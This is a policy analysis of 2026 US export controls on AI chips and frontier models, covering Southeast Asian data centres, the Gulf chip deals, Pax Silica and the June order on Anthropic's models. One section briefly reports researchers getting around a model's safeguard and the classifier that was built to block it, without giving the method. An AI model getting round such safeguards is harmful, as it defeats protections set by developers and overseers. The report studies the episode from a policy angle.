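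| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

Four of Nvidia's racks, each holding 72 of its newest chips, would exceed the limit, which is tiny by the standards of frontier AI. A training run of 10^26 operations would take 758 H100s more than ten years at 40 per cent of their top speed. The same chips could still train a smaller model, adapt an existing one or answer requests from many users. BIS says it wants to restrict both the training and the running of advanced models, which partly explains the low limit.

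WilmerHale notes that the Diffusion Rule let firms export more than twice as much without a licence. The old allowance of 26,900,000 TPP per customer per year applied to shipments, whereas the new limit applies to the computing power that restricted companies can use. An operator can therefore own 50,000 chips without needing a licence under the end-use control if few of them serve such companies.

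It is less clear whether each restricted customer has its own limit. Katten advises operators to keep a count for each group of related customers. WilmerHale describes the count as covering the access that restricted companies receive, which suggests a single total for all of them. If so, ten unrelated Chinese start-ups renting 80 H100s each would together trigger the licence requirement, although none has enough chips to do anything significant. Operators would be wise to assume a single total until BIS answers the question.

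Chips split between buildings still count together if the sites are linked, because the definition covers data centres that share resources and workloads as a unified whole, including through digital connections. This matters most for training, because the chips working on one large model must constantly exchange results. A company that needs chips only to answer users' requests could more easily rent 700 from each of several unconnected operators, and the published terms do not clearly prohibit this.

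### How suppliers are supposed to check

Under American export law, a supplier "knows" something if it is aware of a high probability that it is true. BIS now expects suppliers to find out how a data centre screens its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre will not or cannot answer, the law presumes that the supplier knows about a prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. A Malaysian operator that considers its customer list confidential may therefore be unable to buy chips.

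The obligation continues after delivery. If an operator buys chips for local banks and later rents them to a Chinese developer above the limit, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs a licence. The requirement applies even to an owner that had no part in the original purchase, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier also cannot avoid the rule by building American chips into a foreign-made server.

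These checks rely heavily on companies' own records. BIS cannot see how many chips each customer in Jakarta is using, and a dishonest operator could invent a customer list. But a seller with billions of dollars in future sales at stake has good reason to investigate suspicious buyers, which raises p in the earlier compliance condition.

The threat of losing future chip supplies works better on an operator that plans to expand than on one whose data centre is already full. BIS can also put a company on the Entity List, its list of foreign parties that need a licence to receive specified American goods. Some operators will fear being listed more than losing a few shipments.

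### The 90-day deadline and the exemptions

A data centre that already served restricted companies above the limit has 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if it wants to continue. After that, the data centre may "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale says the rule does not identify which prohibition these licences would lift, so an operator could have trouble working out what to apply for. Shipments already on their way when the rule appeared have 30 days to arrive under the old terms.

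BIS will consider applications case by case, which is more lenient than its presumption of denial for most direct sales to restricted companies. But an operator cannot sign a two-year contract with a Chinese customer based on an application that might be refused.

Commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or videos to show a user, are exempt if the computing power serves only that purpose and the supplier reports the arrangement. A Chinese shopping company can therefore use a large cluster in Thailand to rank its products, but not to write their descriptions, because the exemption excludes anything that generates new content. The exemption is uncertain because, as Katten points out, operators serving recommender systems need a licence after 90 days according to the rule's introduction, while the binding text exempts them.

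### Licences for five countries

The second main part of the rule now requires a licence for any shipment of the listed chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS believes there is a "higher-than-normal risk" that someone will divert them. The requirement applies whatever the buyer plans to do with the chips, even to a university in São Paulo that has never had a Chinese customer. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting one of two senior officials. The United Arab Emirates faces a similar requirement on separate terms.

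BIS will judge these applications partly on how well the country controls its own exports and how far it cooperates with American enforcement, according to a second article in the National Law Review (2026). CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* reports that Singapore and Malaysia have export control laws, Thailand has not fully implemented its system, and Indonesia has no dedicated one. An Indonesian company could therefore do worse than a Singaporean company that keeps poorer records.

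Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent do not need these licences. The supplier must instead send the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) a monthly report listing the parties, products, quantities and total computing power. The exemption applies only to the five-country licences, so an American cloud company in Malaysia still needs permission to rent computing power above the limit to Chinese customers. BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* (2026) gives the reporting instructions and states that they may change.

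BIS will also watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the American export system. A state could lose sales of unrelated goods because it failed to stop a private company from passing on chips.

A smaller change targets chips that Chinese companies design and have made in foreign factories. Factories and packaging firms now have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip needs no licence, and they need a licence for certain chips if the designer is neither "approved" nor "authorized". The change also affects Israel, a close American partner. Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorized, according to Holland & Knight, so those without existing approval face immediate disruption.

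### Security, safety or commerce?

Almost all of the rule's terms are security conditions.

| Term | Kind of condition | Does it concern how AI is tested or used? |
|---|---|---|
| Licence above 12,000,000 TPP for restricted companies | Security | No, only who uses the computing power |
| Checks on customers and their owners | Security | No |
| Exemption for recommender systems | Security | Use, but no safety test |
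| Five-country licences, with cooperation as a factor | Security, partly political | No |
| Exemption for American-owned recipients | Security and commercial | No |
| Limits on factories that make others' designs | Security, possibly commercial | No |

The exemption for American-owned companies is the hardest to classify. BIS can more easily demand records from a company headquartered in Seattle than from one in Kuala Lumpur, which is a genuine security reason for treating them differently. But the exemption also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors that want the same chips. Under the earlier test, the government might still want easier terms for companies it can supervise, even if those companies earned nothing from the terms. It could offer the same terms to Malaysian companies that accept equally close supervision, but has not.

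None of the terms is a safety condition. BIS mentions weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks among its reasons, but it does not require a developer to test whether a model could help with either. Suppose a French company trains a model in Norway that can help people make pathogens. If it has no restricted customers or owners, the rule does not require a licence for the computing power, however dangerous the model. The same data centre would need a licence if a Chinese hospital trained a harmless diagnostic model on 800 H100s there.

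BIS could have used the same licences to require safety terms, but chose not to. It could, for example, exempt a data centre whose large customers let an outside body test their models before release. That would be hard to administer and developers would object, but the same is true of any requirement that companies investigate their customers' customers.

### How the five countries responded

The four Southeast Asian governments have responded mildly, and none has refused to cooperate. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 17 November that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls. But he said it can help American officials carry out checks there and will act against companies that use Singapore to evade such controls, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. This position lets Singapore keep its own law while giving the United States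 much of the information it wants.

Singapore's digital and trade ministries had made a similar point in a joint statement, quoted by Ang, which said that they "do not condone companies using their association with Singapore" to break other countries' laws. On 18 November the digital ministry announced that its minister, Josephine Teo, and Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, had agreed to work on practical arrangements for "trusted access" to American technology, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026).

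Singapore's role in the chip trade helps explain its cooperation. It accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's reported revenue, but only 1 per cent of the chips were in use there, according to 2025 statistics in Head Topics. Wong said the vast majority of chips sold through Singapore never enter the country. The government can lose some of that trade without much difficulty, but it does not want to lose the chips its own companies use.

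American officials already carried out a check at Megaspeed in Singapore in June 2025, four months after Singapore's police and customs began investigating several companies. The check evidently did not settle the matter, since American investigators are still looking into the company. A visit can show whether chips are in one building on one day, but it reveals much less about chips that a subsidiary bought elsewhere.

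Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that data centre operators should comply with the American rule. He promised to seek clarification and to inform all 117 approved projects once the requirements were clear. He said Malaysia had seen no evidence of illegal re-exports by tenants of its data centres and "cannot simply accuse" them. Malaysian officials had already begun checking whether anyone had re-exported imported chips.

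Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said her government was prepared and would look more closely at data centres, because it did not want Thailand to become a hub for sending American chips to China. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking companies how it might affect investment. Earlier in the year, Indonesian officials raided Megaspeed's local subsidiary in an inquiry the FBI requested and found racks with no AI chips, according to Ang.

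Ang and Head Topics report on the Southeast Asian governments but include no response from Brazil. Brazil's position may differ because it is far from the region where most of the reported smuggling took place and cannot rely on those governments' negotiations with Washington.

The four governments' restraint is consistent with the earlier inequality, since their outside option is poor. But the rule is not an agreement, and it took effect without needing the consent of any of the five. They can choose only how much to help enforce it, and may get easier licences in return. Three of them, Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia, have also signed the WAICO agreement but are still subject to American conditions.

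### The cost to the region

Investors reacted quickly. IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation* reports that on 17 November shares in MN Holdings and Critical Holdings, two Malaysian companies exposed to the data centre boom, each fell nearly 20 per cent. YTL Power, which works with Nvidia, fell almost 10 per cent. These one-day falls mostly reflect surprise, and prices could recover if BIS grants licences freely.

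The sums at risk are nonetheless large, although much of the money would stay even under strict licensing because many projects have American owners or no large Chinese customers. Malaysia has recorded 385.7 billion ringgit (nearly $100 billion) of data centre investment since 2021, and Thailand had attracted about $22.6 billion by February 2026. According to CNA, the UN's trade and development body counted $9 billion for Thailand and $4 billion for Malaysia in the first three quarters of 2025.

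Operators with Chinese customers are likely to suffer most. Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, told CNA that he expected new projects to be delayed by months and lenders to wait until they knew when the chips would arrive. He said some Malaysian deals had been on hold before the announcement. Telephone companies, research institutes and governments also need licences if they want to own their chips, but they are less affected if they rent from an American cloud company.

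The rule thus encourages the five countries to use AI on American-owned computers. That option may also be restricted. President Trump has recently talked about restricting the data centres that American companies run abroad, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), although it is unclear whether this will become policy.

### Closing a gap or governing other countries' companies?

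BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", and it has a strong case on practical grounds, because a Chinese developer that rents 20,000 chips in Malaysia can train the same model as one that owns the same number in Shanghai. If the United States has good reason to ban the sale, it is odd to allow the rental without requiring a licence.

IBTimes UK reports that China's Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the restrictions economic coercion and promised "necessary measures" on 17 November, just before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping. The charge is weak against the refusal of new chips, because the Nicaragua judgment did not treat the American embargo as a breach of the non-intervention principle. It is stronger against the threat of import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, which uses unrelated trade to influence how another state enforces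 its laws. China is also poorly placed to object to controls on trade between other countries, because it announced its own for rare earths in October 2025.

Foreign companies have a stronger objection. A data centre owner in Thailand may have bought its chips lawfully in 2024 without being told that renting them to a Chinese company might need American permission, so it never agreed to that term. If suppliers can add terms after delivery, buyers will pay less for American chips and look harder for alternatives.

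BIS's earlier guidance supports the owner. BIS advised in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not subject to export controls, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. BIS reasoned that the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. The new rule gets around this by regulating the hardware. Formally, the data centre needs a licence because it has changed what its chips are for.

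BIS also claims that a 2023 rule already covered some rentals. That rule required a licence to export chips "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, and BIS now says the phrase includes a Chinese company that uses more than half of a data centre's computing power remotely. On this reading, a Malaysian operator that rented 60 per cent of its capacity to a Chinese company in 2024 may have received its chips unlawfully. BIS invites companies in that position to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such claims "contestable", but that seems too favourable to BIS because the 2023 text did not mention remote use.

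The gap argument also overlooks that an operator can end a rental, which is an advantage for the United States. Yet in January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased the policy on direct sales, and the bureau now considers some exports of H200-class chips to China case by case. An American official might therefore approve the sale of 1,000 H200s to a Chinese company but refuse to let it rent 1,000 in Malaysia. Those two decisions make sense together if the aim is to limit the total and decide each case, but not if renting is supposed to be more dangerous than buying.

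Congress could settle the question of BIS's authority. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend export controls to cloud computing, which suggests that it once doubted it could do so alone. A company that challenged the rule in court would probably cite the bill. According to WilmerHale, the bill had some bipartisan support but had not become law when the rule appeared. It will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

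BIS has meanwhile continued to act against individual companies. On 23 November it added seven companies from Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List, according to the list of federal notices in PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2025).

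## Gulf chip agreements and the Pax Silica group

The November 2026 rule took effect for Malaysia and Brazil without their agreement. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), by contrast, spent more than two years negotiating terms for buying American chips. Its government and main AI company can now import them without a licence. In return, the UAE cut ties with Chinese technology firms and promised very large investments in the United States. It may also have to give up control of the AI company.

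### Microsoft's stake in G42

G42 is an Abu Dhabi technology group chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser. From November 2023 the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar needed American licences for advanced chips, although officials were supposed to presume approval for most buyers there, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023). G42 was a harder case because it used Huawei equipment and held a stake in ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

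G42 dropped both in 2024, according to CoinGape's *UAE's Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. That April, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. The two companies also consulted the US and UAE governments and signed what they called an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, though neither government was a party to it. They promised to follow American and international rules on trade, security and "responsible AI".

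The promise on responsible AI comes closest to a safety condition in any of the Gulf agreements. The companies announced it without publishing the full text, so outsiders cannot tell whether it requires anyone to test a model. Microsoft also had a conflict of interest as supervisor, since it had a share in G42's profits and wanted to sell G42 cloud services.

### The campus and the first chips

In May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the US and UAE governments announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. G42 (2026) calls it the largest planned outside the United States. According to official summaries, the UAE agreed to bring its security rules closer to American ones and to pay for data centres in the United States at least as large as those it built at home. News reports described a draft agreement that would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of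 them for G42.

The chips came more slowly. American officials reportedly withheld the first licences until the UAE had firm plans for matching investments, a commercial condition. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, and said the company had met strict security and reporting requirements.

These numbers are easier to compare when converted to electricity use. The first cluster on the campus, Stargate UAE, will use 1 gigawatt, and G42 expected its first 200 megawatts to start running in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the stages compare as follows.

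| Stage | Power | Approximate number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| G42's approval of November 2025 | 0.07 GW | 35,000 |
| First part of Stargate UAE | 0.2 GW | 100,000 |
| All of Stargate UAE | 1 GW | 500,000 |
| Whole campus | 5 GW | 2.5 million |

The approval would thus have filled only about a third of the first part, but it was still generous by earlier standards. Under the chip ratings in American export rules, 35,000 GB300s are equivalent to about 119,000 H100s. That is more than twice what the Biden administration's abandoned Diffusion Rule would have allowed the entire UAE by the end of 2027 without special approval.

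### Licence-free until April 2027

In July 2026 the United States removed the numerical limit. The rule in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) allows the UAE's government agencies to receive advanced chips without a licence. It does the same for G42, its cloud division Core42, and eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also promised to look favourably on applications involving MGX, another Emirati company.

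Everyone else in the UAE still needs a licence. A company can ask to join the approved list, and the Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. The decision depends partly on the company's record of complying with export rules.

BIS gave reasons that went well beyond chips, including Emirati investment of over $1 trillion in the United States and the UAE's "key role" in Operation Epic Fury. That operation was the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026 (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). A state without an army or a sovereign wealth fund would have had little hope of the same treatment, even with perfect export records.

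The approval of G42 and Core42 expires after 270 days, on 6 April 2027. To keep it, they must "become U.S. companies" or apply again. The rule does not define a US company. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that export control lawyers had never seen such a clause and did not know whether G42 could satisfy it by registering in an American state or would have to sell a majority of its shares. G42 has held exploratory talks about such a sale but has announced no deal.

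American control would make it easier to demand G42's records and punish its managers, so the clause has a plausible security purpose. The clause could also just give Washington something to trade at renewal. EnterpriseAM suggests that the administration might want a stake for its own sake, as it did with the chipmaker Intel. Either way, American control would seriously hurt G42's business, because the company sells "sovereign AI" to governments that want their data beyond the reach of American courts, and it could hardly promise that under American ownership.

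The November 2026 rule kept the UAE's arrangement. Holland & Knight describes a new licence requirement for the UAE with an exception for preapproved entities, while National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) does not mention the UAE among the newly covered countries. The two accounts probably differ because of how the rules were drafted. According to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*, the binding text of the July rule created the exception only for the less powerful of two classes of chip. For the more powerful class, BIS relied on its explanatory notes and on a worldwide licence requirement that it enforced selectively. The November rule abolished the worldwide requirement, so BIS needed a separate one for the UAE.

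Preapproval does not cover every use of the chips. G42 still needs a licence to rent Chinese companies more computing power than the November rule allows. That limit is equivalent to a few hundred chips, a very small share of the millions the campus is designed for.

### Who checks

BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE and works with Emirati authorities to stop smuggling. One officer could not count the chips on a 5-gigawatt campus, so the bureau must rely heavily on company reports and on the American firms that run much of the equipment. These firms have reason to be careful because they also need BIS's goodwill in other matters.

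The terms of the July rule are public, including the list of approved companies and the expiry date. But the public knows the Microsoft assurances, the campus agreement and the November 2025 reporting requirements mainly from summaries by the parties. If G42 broke a term of these arrangements, outsiders might never find out. The United States could punish a breach by letting the approval lapse or ending it early, but the chips already in Abu Dhabi would stay there.

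### Saudi Arabia's terms

Saudi Arabia started from the same position but has got less so far. Its buyer is Humain, an AI company set up in May 2025 and owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund.

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for the main company, November 2025 | 35,000 GB300 equivalents for G42 | 35,000 GB300 equivalents for Humain |
| Position after July 2026 | No licence for the government and approved companies | Licence still required |
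| Investment pledged in the United States | $1.4 trillion | Almost $1 trillion |
| Pax Silica | Joined in January 2026 | Talks at an early stage in January 2026 |

The Commerce Department announced the two November 2025 approvals together and described their security and reporting requirements in the same words. The July rule then changed only the UAE's status. Investment cannot fully explain the difference, because Saudi Arabia's pledge is also very large. The UAE had started addressing American concerns about China earlier than Saudi Arabia had, and BIS gave it credit for its military help. However, nobody has publicly told Humain to become an American company. A buyer that must apply for each licence has less freedom to expand, but it may keep more control over who owns it.

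### What Pax Silica members sign and receive

Pax Silica is a US-led group of states that cooperate on supplies of minerals, chips, energy and AI infrastructure. Seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025, and it had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026).

| Joined | Signatories |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States |
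| January 2026 | Qatar, UAE |
| February 2026 | India |
| March 2026 | Sweden |
| By late June 2026 | Finland, Norway, Philippines |
| June 2026 | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, Netherlands, Panama |

The dates for India and Sweden come from the online encyclopaedia entry *Pax Silica*. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists Finland, Norway and the Philippines as members but gives no joining dates. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) names the June group but describes the five countries outside Europe as about to sign. Taiwan takes part and has endorsed the declaration in a joint statement but has not signed it.

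The declaration does not appear to be binding, according to Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions*. Members say they will work together in areas ranging from mineral refining to frontier models. They also say they will reduce "coercive dependencies", which in practice mostly means dependence on China, and agree to protect sensitive technology and infrastructure from undue foreign control. The published terms include no quotas, inspections or penalties.

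In return, members get contacts and some help with investment. The Emirati minister Saeed Al Hajeri said his country would get faster American reviews of its investments and "seats on the table", according to The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica to boost AI goals* (2026). The Philippines is preparing an industrial zone for Pax Silica projects. Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads the group, has promised a "Pax Pass" that would speed shipments of AI equipment through Panama for trusted partners.

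Pax Silica members are still subject to American chip controls. On 15 November 2026 ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration, which calls the protection of sensitive technology a "shared endeavor" and sets up working groups, according to Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). Singapore was among the signatories, and the next day BIS released the rule that requires a licence for most advanced chips sent there. A government that joins Pax Silica to get chips should therefore get a separate written promise about licences, as the UAE did.

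All ten signatories had joined by February 2026, and the EU and its member states were absent. This may only reflect who was invited, since the event was a retreat for founders. Still, the group's most detailed statement on security covers fewer than half of its members.

### The American AI Exports Program

Pax Silica has no chips of its own to distribute. The American AI Exports Program, which Trump ordered in July 2025, is closer to a sales offer. It invites groups of American companies to propose complete packages for foreign buyers. Each package includes chips and data centre equipment, data services, models, security measures, and applications for fields such as health care or farming. The government can then support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees, insurance and diplomatic help.

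A hospital system in a middle-income country might need all of these. If it bought only chips, it would still have to find engineers, software and a model that works in its language. A package with an American loan could get a service running much sooner, though the system would depend on one group of suppliers for almost everything.

The order's stated conditions apply mainly to the sellers. They have to name the countries they want to supply, say who will build and run the data centres, and comply with American rules on exports, investment abroad and end users. The buyer meets these conditions indirectly, through its contract. In Malaysia, for example, the program would not remove the need for a chip licence. The program's security measures are meant to protect models and systems from attack, but the order does not require testing whether a model could help someone carry out an attack.

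### Are there any safety conditions?

The Gulf chip agreements contain almost no safety conditions. The July rule on the UAE regulates who receives chips, but not how anyone trains or tests a model. OpenAI could therefore train a model at the Abu Dhabi campus without testing it for dangerous abilities and still comply with the rule. The November rule also formally ended the Diffusion Rule's unenforced controls on the weights of the most capable closed models. The Gulf campuses will probably hold such weights, and theft of the weights would then be a serious risk even if no chips left the campuses.

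The San Francisco Declaration comes slightly closer. Its definition of sensitive technologies includes those whose "misuse" could threaten members' economic or national security, and one proposed working group will deal with the security and resilience of AI. The group could agree on common tests for models, but the declaration does not call for them.

In June 2026, 35 countries signed a separate Pax Silica statement on AI opportunity. According to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), they committed themselves to domestic policies that favor growth over strict regulation. Helberg said governments should not see AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". The statement only declares intent, so a signatory can still require tests before release. But an official who proposed such a law might have to explain to Washington why it did not conflict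 with the statement.

### Dependence and exported capacity

Critics object that both arrangements tie members to one supplier. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that some in India see Pax Silica as a "club" whose members could exploit bottlenecks in the chip supply chain. IBTimes UK's *US‑Led Pax Silica Push Might Isolate China* reports that the State Department calls the group a "positive-sum partnership" and denies wanting to isolate anyone. The group can diversify mineral supplies, which would help all its members. It does much less to reduce dependence on American chips, and the United States has little reason to change that. Members can still deal with China, as Kazakhstan did when it signed both the Pax Silica declaration and the WAICO agreement within about a month.

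Another objection is that the United States is putting sensitive capacity in a dangerous place. Abu Dhabi is within range of Iranian missiles, and the war stopped ship traffic through the Strait of Hormuz for several weeks in 2026. A hostile state might try to destroy the campus or steal from it. Core42 replies that the UAE's new export status will strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). The company has an obvious interest in saying so, and although closer cooperation with American inspectors should help against smuggling, it would not help against missiles. The matching data centres are a better answer, because if the UAE pays for them, the United States will not lose its lead in compute by building abroad.

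### What capital and energy buy

The Gulf agreements also favour rich buyers. The earlier inequality described a buyer choosing whether to accept a supplier's terms, but the supplier has a choice too. Let G be what it gains from the deal, and R the risk that it takes by selling with no conditions. Suppose, for simplicity, that each unit of burden on the buyer, C, removes one unit of risk. The supplier then sells if G > R − C, and the buyer still accepts if C < B − O, where B is the value of access and O is its best alternative. Both agree when

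R − G < C < B − O

If B is 10, O is 3 and R is 8, the buyer will accept any burden below 7. A poor country that offers the supplier nothing (G = 0) would have to bear a burden of more than 8, so there is no deal. If G is 2, the burden must be between 6 and 7. If G is 6, it can be anywhere between 2 and 7, and a good negotiator can push for the lower end.

The UAE has a large G. It has money to invest and can supply power on a scale that American developers struggle to find at home. It also owns shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, so a dispute would hurt American companies too. This helps explain why G42 got chips without a licence while a similarly honest Indonesian company has to apply for one.

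But wealth has not given the UAE a good alternative to American chips. Huawei cannot supply 5 gigawatts' worth, and G42 has already removed its Huawei equipment. Washington can therefore still demand a lot, and it can demand more each time an approval expires, as the clause on becoming a US company shows. The UAE would be safer with a long-term agreement than with a generous one that it must renew after nine months.

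Supporters of these deals can fairly say that a rich buyer is also easier to hold to its commitments, because it has more to lose from a breach and can afford proper security. But a large investment pays the seller to accept more risk from the chips without reducing that risk. R also includes only the risk that worries the United States, not the danger to countries outside the deal. The poorer countries that Pax Silica and the exports program are meant to attract would bear some of that danger but lack the money to negotiate terms like the UAE's.

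## Access to frontier models: the June 2026 export order and open-weight releases

A country without advanced chips can use the strongest American models over the internet if the developer and the US government permit it. In June 2026 the United States barred foreigners, including citizens of its closest allies, from two of those models, and it lifted the ban 18 days later. Open-weight models, which come mainly from Chinese developers, are somewhat less capable, but no government can switch them off.

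### The order of 12 June

On 9 June the American developer Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and passed certain questions about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that look for and repair software flaws. About 200 firms, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, had access to Mythos through Glasswing that month, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

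Researchers at Amazon then found a way around one of Fable 5's safeguards, and US officials heard about it. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. This included Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) describes the order as the first export control aimed at specific AI models.

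| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | An executive order sets up voluntary cooperation between developers and the government on frontier models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence for foreign access; Anthropic disables both models |
| 23 June | An American customer sues the government |
| 26 June | The department lets named "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 |
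| 30 June | The department lifts the order |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The order was defensible as a precaution. Anthropic had warned that Fable 5 could cause serious damage without its safeguards, so officials had reason to act before they knew how much the new method could unlock. It apparently unlocked little, since Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models already on the market, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, could produce the same results. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and the claim that government testers found the safeguards "extraordinarily strong" also comes from its post.

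Even if officials were right about the danger, nationality was a poor way to decide who could use Fable 5. The order's terms would have let an American criminal keep using it while barring a Canadian hospital's security team.

The letter of 26 June based access on the user's employer instead. It covered more than 100 companies and institutions, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026), along with their foreign employees. A French engineer at a covered American company could therefore use Mythos 5 again, but a French bank could not.

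### Why using a model counted as an export

Export law mostly concerns goods, software and technical information that leave the country. It also covers "deemed exports", in which someone inside the United States shares controlled technology with a foreign national. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a closed model's weights stay on American servers and only the ability to use the model crosses the border. In its June order, the Commerce Department went further than existing export law by treating that use as a transfer of controlled technology.

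According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the letter gave two grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a company to get a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. BIS can do this by letter, without publishing a rule or asking for public comment.

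Neither ground clearly supports the order. The second concerns particular countries, but the order covered every foreigner in the world. The order also went against BIS's long-standing advice that remote use is not an export. The lawyers on Mondaq accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for concern, but they know of no precedent for a licence requirement that broad.

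The order also affected companies that had never knowingly sent anything abroad. The National Law Review warned that a sales or programming tool might automatically pass employees' requests to Fable 5. If one of those employees was foreign, the company could have made an unlicensed export even if no one there had chosen to use the model.

Legion LegalTech, an American start-up with developers in Canada, challenged the order in a federal court in Washington. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, the company argued that no existing export classification covers access to cloud-hosted models. The department lifted the order a week later, which gave Legion most of what it was asking for, so the court may never settle the question.

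BIS's November chip rule controls remote use in a legally safer way, but it does not cover data centres in the United States, where developers typically host closed models. To cut off a model's foreign users again, the government would probably have to send another letter like the one in June, which would have the same legal weaknesses.

### What Anthropic agreed to

The dispute ended in a bargain. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable was in "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says that in over 99 per cent of cases it blocks the method Amazon reported. The classifier also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often than before.

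Anthropic made four broader commitments as well:

- It will give designated officials early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that they can test the models and their safeguards before a broad release.
- It will quickly report serious ways around its safeguards and share the fixes for testing.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
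- It will help develop a voluntary security and testing standard for the whole industry.

The first commitment is close to a safety condition, and the American chip rules contain nothing like it. In a letter quoted by DW, Lutnick said the restrictions ended after Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, among other things. The published version of Anthropic's commitments includes no penalty, but the government has little need for one because another letter could cut Anthropic off from all its foreign customers within hours. That would punish the company much faster than refusing a data centre its next delivery of chips would punish the data centre.

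Foreign governments gained no rights from this bargain. American officials will test the next model before a Japanese bank uses it, but Anthropic did not promise to show Japan the results. If the officials object, Japanese users could lose access without their government having any say.

Clear criteria would at least make such decisions easier to predict. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. It warned that if any narrow way around a safeguard were enough to justify withdrawing a model, developers could release almost nothing, because nobody knows how to make safeguards perfect.

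Anthropic has since proposed scoring each such weakness on four criteria: how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. A company has an interest in a scale that rates its own failures as minor, so governments should set the thresholds. But a weakness that helps a user no more than a free Chinese model does would score low on any reasonable version of the first criterion.

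### How allies and customers reacted

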